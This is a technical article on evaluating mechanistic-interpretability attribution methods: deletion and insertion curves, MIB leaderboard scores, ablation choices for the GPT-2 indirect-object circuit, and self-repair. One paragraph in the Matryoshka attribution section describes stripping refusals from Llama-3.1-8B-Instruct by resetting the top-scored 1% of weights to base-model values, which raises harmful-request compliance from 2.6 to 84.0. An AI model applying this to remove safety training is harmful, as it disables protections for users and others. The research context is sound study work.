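Restoring the components in the same order gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, and an insertion area of 0.83.

| Order | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Output during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| a, c, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| c, a, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

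Insertion gives the rankings a, b, c and a, c, b the same area, because the output is already at its maximum once a is restored. The area therefore doesn't reflect that b is a working backup and c does nothing. Deletion does reflect the backup, but it gives a, c, b the same area as c, a, b, even though the latter ranks the idle component first, because the output stays at 1 whether a or c is removed first.

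Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives 0.33, 0 and −0.33, which separates all three orders. A random ranking should also average zero, because deleting in one order passes through the same partial models as inserting in the reverse order. With evenly spaced steps, the two areas therefore have the same average over all orders (0.72 in this network).

### Faithfulness at ten circuit sizes

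*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made the insertion curve the basis of a public leaderboard, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating a variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than single neurons on the second track.

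The circuit track has four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the arithmetic task, it adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. The third task is a set of simple multiple-choice questions about the color of an object that the prompt has just described. The fourth, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the color questions correctly, so it is tested only on indirect object identification.

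Every prompt comes with a fixed contrasting input. If Nick and John visit a car dealership in the prompt and Nick then offers someone a nail, the partner has Bob offer it instead, so that neither Nick nor John is the obvious answer. To test a circuit C, the researcher sets everything outside it to its value on the contrasting input and measures m, the difference between the logits of the correct and the contrasting answer. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.) If N is the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of the circuit is

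f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues rank the edges, build circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, and compute two areas, where k is the share of edges that the circuit keeps:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

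CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the insertion curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

The MIB benchmark has no deletion curve. Researchers have tried to test whether a circuit is complete by ablating it and checking what the rest of the model can still do, but Mueller and colleagues point out that a model's performance is easy to damage without removing the whole circuit. The objection is fair, but insertion alone does not detect backup components.

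The choice of circuit sizes gives most of the weight to large circuits. The ten circuits keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and the trapezoid rule weights each by the width of the intervals around it. The circuit with half of the edges therefore has a weight of 40%, and the full model, which is the same for every ranking, has a weight of 25%. The circuits with at most 1% of the edges have a combined weight of 1.4%. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the benchmark for this, since small circuits are the ones people hope to understand.

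It also explains the scores of random rankings. A random half of the edges recovers almost none of the behavior, and the full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. The curve stays near 0 up to k = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, so the region under it is roughly a triangle with an area of 0.25. In the benchmark, random rankings get a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. A method can therefore beat the random baseline just by recovering some of the behavior with half of the model.

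### Why CPR can exceed 1

Faithfulness has no upper limit, because a circuit can leave out components that make the correct answer less likely. Suppose four components contribute +4, +2, −1 and −3 to the logit difference, which is 0 when all four are ablated. The full model has a logit difference of 2. A circuit with only the two positive components has a logit difference of 6, so its faithfulness is 6/2 = 3.

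The table shows what happens to the two areas if we restore these components in different orders, in steps of a quarter:

| Order | Faithfulness after each step | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect: +4, +2, −1, −3 | 2, 3, 2.5, 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| By size of effect: +4, −3, +2, −1 | 2, 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Two strongest last: +2, −1, +4, −3 | 1, 0.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.13 | 0.63 |

CPR is highest when the harmful components are added last. This makes it suitable for finding which components promote a behavior, but not for explaining what the model does, since the model contains the harmful components too. Mueller and colleagues regard both aims as legitimate, and build circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and the highest absolute scores for CMD.

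CMD penalizes overshooting, but it does not distinguish the last two orders in the table. They tie on both areas, although one starts with the two strongest components and the other ends with them. The circuit that contains only the +2 component has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because the three components outside it cancel.

In real models, a method can do well on one area and poorly on the other. For Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, EAP has a CMD of 0.15, far better than the 0.72 of random rankings, but its CPR of 0.27 is about the same as their 0.28. EAP's performance here depends on whether its scores are sorted by absolute value, as for CMD, or by signed value, as for CPR.

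### Which methods lead

EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two inputs, did best on average on both areas. Its CPR ranged from 0.98 on the harder science questions to 3.70 for Gemma-2 on the indirect-object task. The table gives the CMD for some model and task combinations, and lower CMD is better. The last column is for a small extra model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. This column gives the probability that an edge in the true circuit ranks above an edge outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

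| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, indirect object | Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged within each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
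| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

The dashes mark runs that would have taken too much time or memory. Information flow routes score an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without any intervention. A mask is trained by gradient descent to identify which edges can be removed without changing the model's output.

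The curves clearly show some failures. On three of the combinations, information flow routes have a worse CMD than a random ranking. The differences among the better methods are less clear. On GPT-2 small, five of them have a CMD between 0.02 and 0.03, and I would not treat differences that small as meaningful. Their order also changes on other tasks.

Surprisingly, exact patching does far worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the true effect of ablating each edge. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of ablating one edge alone may poorly predict the effect of ablating many together. For example, in the network min(1, a + b), a and b each have a single effect of zero, but ablating both changes the output.

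The benchmark has a correct ranking only for the known circuit, and the order of the methods is different there. EAP-IG leads on the curves but only ties with information flow routes at 0.71. Exact patching, the best method for GPT-2 small by CMD, ranks the true edges below the others more often than not. This is one small model with one circuit, and the random rankings' score of 0.44 suggests considerable noise. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the area under a curve as a measure of whether a method finds the right components. Research on saliency maps has met the same difficulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on identical benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

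### A ranking trained for the curve

The methods above compute scores first and get a curve from them afterwards. Matryoshka attribution, published in September 2026, trains the scores on the task that the curve measures. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher values for higher scores.
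3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its own value and its value on the contrasting input, in the proportion given by its mask value.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the output favors the original answer more strongly.

As k grows, no mask value decreases, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones and a single ranking has to work for all sizes. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of this training gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients with scores shifted by a constant. Further training can correct errors in integrated gradients.

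The method ranked first on the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6 on hidden test data, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up by 46% to 343% on each combination of model and task.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favor the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. Their average distance from f = 1 must then be at least 4.6, so their CMD is also at least 4.6, about six times as bad as a random ranking's. The circuits are very good at the task but behave very differently from the model. The method isn't at fault, because it optimized the objective it was given, and a different objective could have produced circuits that match the model. But the leaderboard result only shows that gradient descent can find components whose removal makes the model favor the correct answer more strongly, not that the scores describe how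 the model normally arrives at that answer.

Arora and colleagues note that faithfulness far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide poor circuits at others, and they propose a measure that avoids this, compactness. It replaces the logit difference with the share of examples on which the circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the contrasting one. This share can't exceed 1. Compactness also averages over a logarithmic scale of sizes, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution's lead over integrated gradients nearly disappears. It does better for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Drawing small values of k more often during training puts it ahead but lowers its CPR.

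There is also evidence that the learned rankings reflect more than the objective. In Llama-3.1, the rankings for subtraction, addition and calculations with months place the same two attention heads near the top, and earlier research had linked these heads to arithmetic.

A more demanding test changes weights instead of activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, but its base model does not. Arora and colleagues scored groups of weights by how much their change between the two models contributed to refusals, then reset the top 1% to their base-model values. This raised the score on a test of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Selecting the 1% with a method related to integrated gradients raised compliance less, to 59.5, and did more harm elsewhere, lowering the instruction-following score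 from 74.7 to 47.5. A deletion or insertion curve would not have shown this difference in side effects, because it tracks only one output measure.

### Ranking heads by activation size

A simple baseline can show how much evidence a good curve provides. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes one based only on activation magnitude.

Their own method needs no contrasting input. It starts at the output with the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the correct token. It carries this direction backward through the layers, using fixed rules to split it between the paths that determine what information moves and the paths that determine where it goes. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction that arrives there. Scoring all heads and neurons takes one forward and one backward pass.

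To test a ranking, they set components to zero and record the probability of the correct token. Disruption is the area under the deletion curve and recovery the area under the insertion curve. The difference between them is the total. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual statements, with the total for the indirect-object task in the last column:

| Ranking | Disruption | Recovery | Total | Total, indirect object |
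|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.77 | 27.55 | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Neurons by activation size | 0.37 | 27.58 | 27.21 | 26.66 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 81.39 | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Heads by activation size | 0.66 | 93.43 | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 0.00 | 123.50 | 123.50 | 86.87 |

Disruption hardly distinguishes the methods. Every ranking except the random one lowers the probability almost immediately, including the ranking of neurons by size, whose recovery is no better than random. That ranking's total of 27.21 therefore reflects only how well it disrupts the model. A recovery of about 27.5 seems to be the floor, like the 0.25 in MIB, since several weak rankings score about that in model after model. This would also explain why random rankings score 7.78 instead of zero, if the steps along the curve are unevenly spaced.

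Ranking heads by activation size beats attribution patching on both tasks and Layer-wise Target Propagation on one. It also beats attribution patching on the indirect-object task in Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B. Yet the ranking ignores the output, so for a given prompt it is the same whichever token one wants to explain. Much of a good curve can evidently come from putting the most active heads first, because heads that write almost nothing into the residual stream can't have much effect.

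It may be unfair to compare this row with methods that rank both heads and neurons. A ranking of heads does not order the neurons, and if the neurons stayed intact while the heads were restored, recovery was easier than for methods that had to rank both.

Layer-wise Target Propagation measures more than size. Jantsch and colleagues found that its scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects of exact activation patching. It loses on the indirect-object task for the same reason that CPR can exceed 1. With only about 0.001% of the components restored, the probability of the correct name rises above 140% of its normal value, then falls as components that oppose the answer return. The method finds a tiny, powerful circuit, but the later fall reduces the area under its curve.

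The method's total also depends heavily on how it divides the signal inside each MLP neuron between two paths. The default is an equal split. Giving one path a tenth and the other nine tenths raises the total on the indirect-object task from 87.74 to 153.37, and giving the first path everything lowers it to 45.04. These changes are larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

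### Predicting the effect of random ablations

Deletion and insertion curves include only the partial models that the ranking under test selects, and better sizes or measures can't remove this limitation. With 1,000 components, an insertion curve includes 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible partial models. If the ranking puts a and c ahead of b, the insertion curve never includes the partial model that would reveal b's role.

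Shah and colleagues used a test without this limitation in 2024. After fitting the scores of their method, COAR, they ablated new random subsets of components and measured the correlation between the actual outputs and those predicted by the summed scores, averaged over examples.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Shah and colleagues treated each of the 22,720 convolution filters as a component and ablated 5% of them at a time. COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. The best of the other methods was to ablate each filter alone, which is close to exact activation patching. Its correlation was only 0.34, or about 12% of the variance, so even the exact effects of single filters are a poor guide to the effect of ablating a thousand at once. This fits the poor result of exact patching on Qwen-2.5 in MIB. In GPT-2, with 64,512 rows of the weight matrices as components,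 COAR's correlation was between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on how many rows were ablated.

The test also separates the three orders of a, b and c. Suppose we ablate each component with probability one half and score them 3, 2 and 1 from first to last. The correlation with the true output is 0.77 for (a, b, c), 0.62 for (a, c, b) and 0.46 for (c, a, b). So this test detects both the backup and the idle component on top, which neither curve does alone.

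But the correlation can't measure the backup properly. In this network, no choice of scores gives a correlation above 0.82, because a sum can't represent the fact that b matters only when a is missing. If we ablate only 5% of the components at a time, we rarely remove a and b together, and the best possible correlation falls to 0.31. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the scores are bad or that no single number per component could predict the effects of ablation. Correlation also ignores scale, so overestimating every effect tenfold would not lower it.

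COAR also has an advantage here because Shah and colleagues fitted its scores to random ablations and then tested them on random ablations, whereas the other methods had a different target. But the advantage extends to ablations of a somewhat different size. In a smaller image classifier, scores fitted with 10% of the filters ablated had a correlation of 0.74 at that level and 0.68 with 15% ablated.

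The later comparisons by Mueller and colleagues and by Jantsch and colleagues use curves instead, perhaps partly because curves take less computation. MIB needs ten circuits to evaluate a ranking, while Shah and colleagues ran between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations to fit COAR's scores in their image classifiers. But most of that computation goes into fitting, and checking finished scores takes far fewer runs. Running the same check on the top rankings on the MIB leaderboard would show whether they predict anything outside the circuits they select.

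## The indirect-object circuit under different ablations

A deletion or insertion curve depends on the value that replaces each ablated component. MIB takes this value from a fixed contrasting prompt for every method, so its leaderboard can't show how much the results depend on that choice. Researchers have examined this dependence most closely for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

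The circuit performs indirect object identification, the MIB task with Mary and John at the store. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice ("John"), and outputting the other ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates. It gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

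They traced the computation backward from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads in the earlier layers detect that the name has occurred before. Four "S-inhibition" heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it keeps the next heads from attending to "John". Three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The last eight are backup name movers, which contribute little until someone ablates the regular ones.

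Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by ablating the heads outside the circuit, leaving all MLP blocks intact, and comparing the remaining logit difference with the full model's. They found that replacing head outputs with zeros gave noisy results, so they instead used each head's average output over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average preserves what these prompts share, including the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which name is repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

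A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and three of the heads that detect the repeated name, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the circuit that leaves out half of the 26 heads. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues also ablated the same heads in both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed. When they removed a whole class of heads, the smaller circuit did badly because it lacked the model's backup heads. The 26-head circuit passed this test, but a search for the most damaging set of heads found gaps of up to 3.09 for it.

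### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much the 87% depended on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They list six choices that anyone testing a circuit by ablation has to make. No two of the seven earlier papers they reviewed had made the same set of choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues |
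|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components, edges, complete paths from input to output | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, the value from another prompt | Average |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specific positions |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted one | Destroy |
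| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and ablating everything else in a clean run both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but the two tests can differ. In the corrupted run, the restored signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit. Ablating all of those edges in a clean run blocks these routes.

Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time for the indirect-object circuit. They expressed faithfulness as a percentage of the model's logit difference and, unlike MIB, did not subtract the fully ablated model's value. Ablating edges, which spares fewer connections than ablating whole heads, raised the typical score to nearly 150%. This is awkward because the edge test best represents the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified their circuit as edges at particular positions. Ablating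 at every position consistently lowered the score. So did replacing the averages with values from single prompts, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

Smaller details also affected the circuit's score. It was higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") than on prompts that mention it second, and it rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues used only about seven per template, and an average over so few prompts may still push the model toward particular names.

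The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging last.

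The percentages for single prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands. This happens easily when the model hardly prefers either name. For example, a logit difference of 0.01 in the model and 1 in the circuit gives 10,000%. But the spread was also large among ordinary prompts. An average near 100% can therefore hide prompts on which the circuit overshoots and others on which it fails. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

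Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. One, in a small attention-only model, completes the list of arguments in a Python function's docstring. In the original evaluation, which replaced the outputs of whole heads with values from other prompts, the circuit chose the right argument 58% of the time, against 56% for the full model. With edge ablation, replacing values with averages gave much better scores than using values from single prompts. Keeping the circuit only at its specified positions lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that it was also important at other positions.

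The other circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. When Miller and colleagues replaced averages with values from a contrasting prompt, its accuracy fell to 0%, far below the 33% expected from guessing. The contrasting prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the patched values push the model toward that sport. The original researchers wanted only to find where the model recalls the fact, and ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of replacement. The results therefore still support their conclusion, but would not support a claim that the circuit is sufficient.

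### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that none of the methods is simply correct, which makes the swings matter more. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads needs the position of each character, which it gets through a single edge from the input.

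The edge carries positional information, which is the same at a given position in every string, so patching the edge with its value from another string changes nothing. Setting it to zero destroys that information and breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had used this model to test three search algorithms. It took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the algorithms searched by patching or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under patching as the correct answer and made all three algorithms score edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly in this model and in a second compiled model.

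They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Setting activations outside the circuit to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute this. Replacing those activations with averages over similar prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose which name.

When the researchers presented these results online, one reader objected that a clearly stated question always has a correct ablation, such as zeros for finding out how a model produces a behavior from scratch. The reply was that this was the point. Another reader noted that averages over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros here, because they also contain no information that a name comes next. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description unless it includes the dataset.

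Replacing a component's value with its average takes less compute than trying many replacement values, but the two can give different results. In the network min(1, a + b), suppose a is 0, and b is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half. Setting b to its average of 1 gives an output of 1, while trying both values of b and averaging the outputs gives 0.5. However, using a value from just one other prompt biases the model toward that prompt's answer, as in the sports circuit.

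### Values that later layers never meet

An ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Later layers learned to process the values that occur in normal runs, which may not include the replacement. Suppose a component has the value 2 on 90% of inputs and 12 on the other 10%, and a later component sets the output according to whether this value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The mean, 3, and zero are both outside this range, so replacing the value with either makes the output wrong on 90% of inputs. Fixing the value at 2 makes the output wrong on only 10%, although a constant 2 contains no more information about the input than a constant 0 or 3.

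*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides this damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the unavoidable loss of information about the current input. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes later layers treat the input as a different one, or when it contradicts the information in the remaining components and produces activations that no real input would cause.

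To reduce spoofing, they replace the component A with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x, with A set to a), M(x))]

M(x) is the full model's prediction, L is a loss that measures how far the ablated prediction is from it, and the expectation is over the task's inputs. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the average. No replacement independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for the different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the example above, a value from a random other input gives the wrong output 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the best constant and 90% for the average.

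Li and Janson measured the effect of ablating each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the first column of numbers shows the effect under optimal ablation as a share of the effect under each other replacement. The second shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from contrasting prompts, in which random names replace the original ones.

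| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over contrasting prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value from a contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation gives an effect about nine times as large as optimal ablation does, and mean ablation gives one about three times as large. The ranking of components also changes, most under zero ablation, so rescaling the scores would not remove the discrepancy.

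Optimal ablation by definition gives the smallest effect of any input-independent replacement, so a small effect isn't by itself evidence that it is a better measure. Its high correlation with results from contrasting prompts is better evidence, because a well-chosen contrasting prompt shares most of its words with the original and so keeps the activations close to normal. A person has to design contrasting prompts, which is difficult for many tasks, whereas the optimal constant works for any task with a loss.

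The circuit tests are harder to interpret. With 1,000 edges kept and the rest ablated, Li and Janson found circuits whose loss was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under contrasting prompts, 62% lower than under averages and 88% lower than under random values. They also compared the circuit of Wang and colleagues with the best circuits a search could find. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the original circuit's. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower than the original's. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because people selected the original circuit after careful study, so it should score well. But the search trains the constants together with the circuit, and many constants trained at once may supply some of the information the task requires, as averages do when they indicate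 that a name comes next.

Li and Janson also looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. An earlier method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", restores a group of layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Replacing the noise with an optimal constant reduced spoofing, which made the important layers stand out more clearly. The largest effect of any five neighboring attention layers at the final token rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average effect for the groups centered on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

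However, optimal ablation measures only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a and b in min(1, a + b) are 1 on every input, the optimal constant for each is 1, and ablating both together has no effect. The choice of dataset therefore still defines the task.

### Backup heads and self-repair

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had begun to affect the output directly. Four of them resembled the regular name movers in normal runs, and the other four behaved in various ways.

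The redundant pair in min(1, a + b) also hides importance, but b has the same value there whether or not a is present, whereas a backup head changes its output when another head is removed. A simple model of a backup has output a + b, with b = max(0, 1 − a). In a normal run, a is 1 and b is 0. Setting a to zero raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1 and a appears to have no effect. Restoring single components identified both members of the redundant pair, but it misses this backup because b's normal value is 0, so restoring it adds nothing. Setting a to zero while holding b at its normal value still reveals a's own contribution, because the output falls to 0.

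*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with values from other prompts. For each layer, the paper compared the direct effect (what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token) with the total change in that logit after ablation. The total change was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also removes input to later layers.

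In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

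Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the total change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head made the correct answer more likely.

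Part of this is a side effect of layer normalization. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream shrinks the stream, which the normalization then scales back up, as it did in the pruned models. If it divides the stream by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, then for a head that feeds only into the output

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

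If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough indication. Among the tokens where one Pythia head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. Zero ablation can therefore overstate or understate a head's effect, since it feeds later layers unusual values but also distorts the scale most.

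Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so partly reducing an important component's measured effect rarely makes it look unimportant. But this argument holds only if the repair is partial, and the 5% drop shows that repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task.

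### Opposition that is already there

Some self-repair comes from components that oppose the answer in normal runs. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the two negative name movers work this way. When the model is about to repeat a word, they lower that word's logit. Ablating the name movers leaves them less to suppress, so the negative heads subtract less. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair that follows when all three name movers are ablated. The backup heads rely on a different mechanism.

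*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) attributes more of the effect to such opposition. It describes seven heads on the indirect-object task as "counterweights", which oppose other components even in the unablated model. On this view, removing the name movers also removes what the counterweights were opposing, and the model needs no special response to damage.

Opposition between components is common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer partly reverses the output of the layer before it in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighboring layers was about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. The pattern developed during training. It was absent from GPT-2, so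 it can't explain the backup heads there. In the five families, however, ablating one layer will also change the next layer's correction of it.

### Finding the backups

If scores from the normal model miss backups, one can ablate the main components first and then score the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each head's ablation effect before and after ablating the three name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the network a + b with b = max(0, 1 − a), the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1 once a is removed, while the effect of removing an idle component stays at 0.

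On their prompts, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single effects would predict. They then tested how well various scores separate the eight known backups from the other 133 heads. The numbers are probabilities that a backup ranks above another head, so 0.5 is chance:

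| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* | 0.665 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

EAP-IG, the best method on average in MIB, is close to chance here. AtP* reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues computed it with and without the name movers and took the difference, so the estimator isn't the main problem. They also prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an idle component, so no score based on these three quantities can distinguish them.

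The result is specific to the name movers. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40. Holding the selected heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, which confirms that these heads are responsible for the repair. But the method requires knowing the main components in advance, and the correct answers it is scored against come from the ablation experiment of Wang and colleagues. A measure closer to that experiment, the change in each head's direct effect, scored 0.971.

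### Matching the replacement to the question

Each of these ablations suits a different question:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| What does the model need to produce the behavior from scratch? | Zeros, or averages over general text |
| Which components distinguish this answer from another? | Values from a contrasting prompt, or averages over prompts without the deciding detail |
| How much does the model lose without the component's information? | The optimal constant |
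| What does the component itself add to the output? | Its direct effect, with later components held fixed |
| Which components can take over from others? | Ablation with and without the main components |

Zero ablation needs the most care, because zero is often far from an activation's normal values. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding it, or at least holding the normalization factors fixed.

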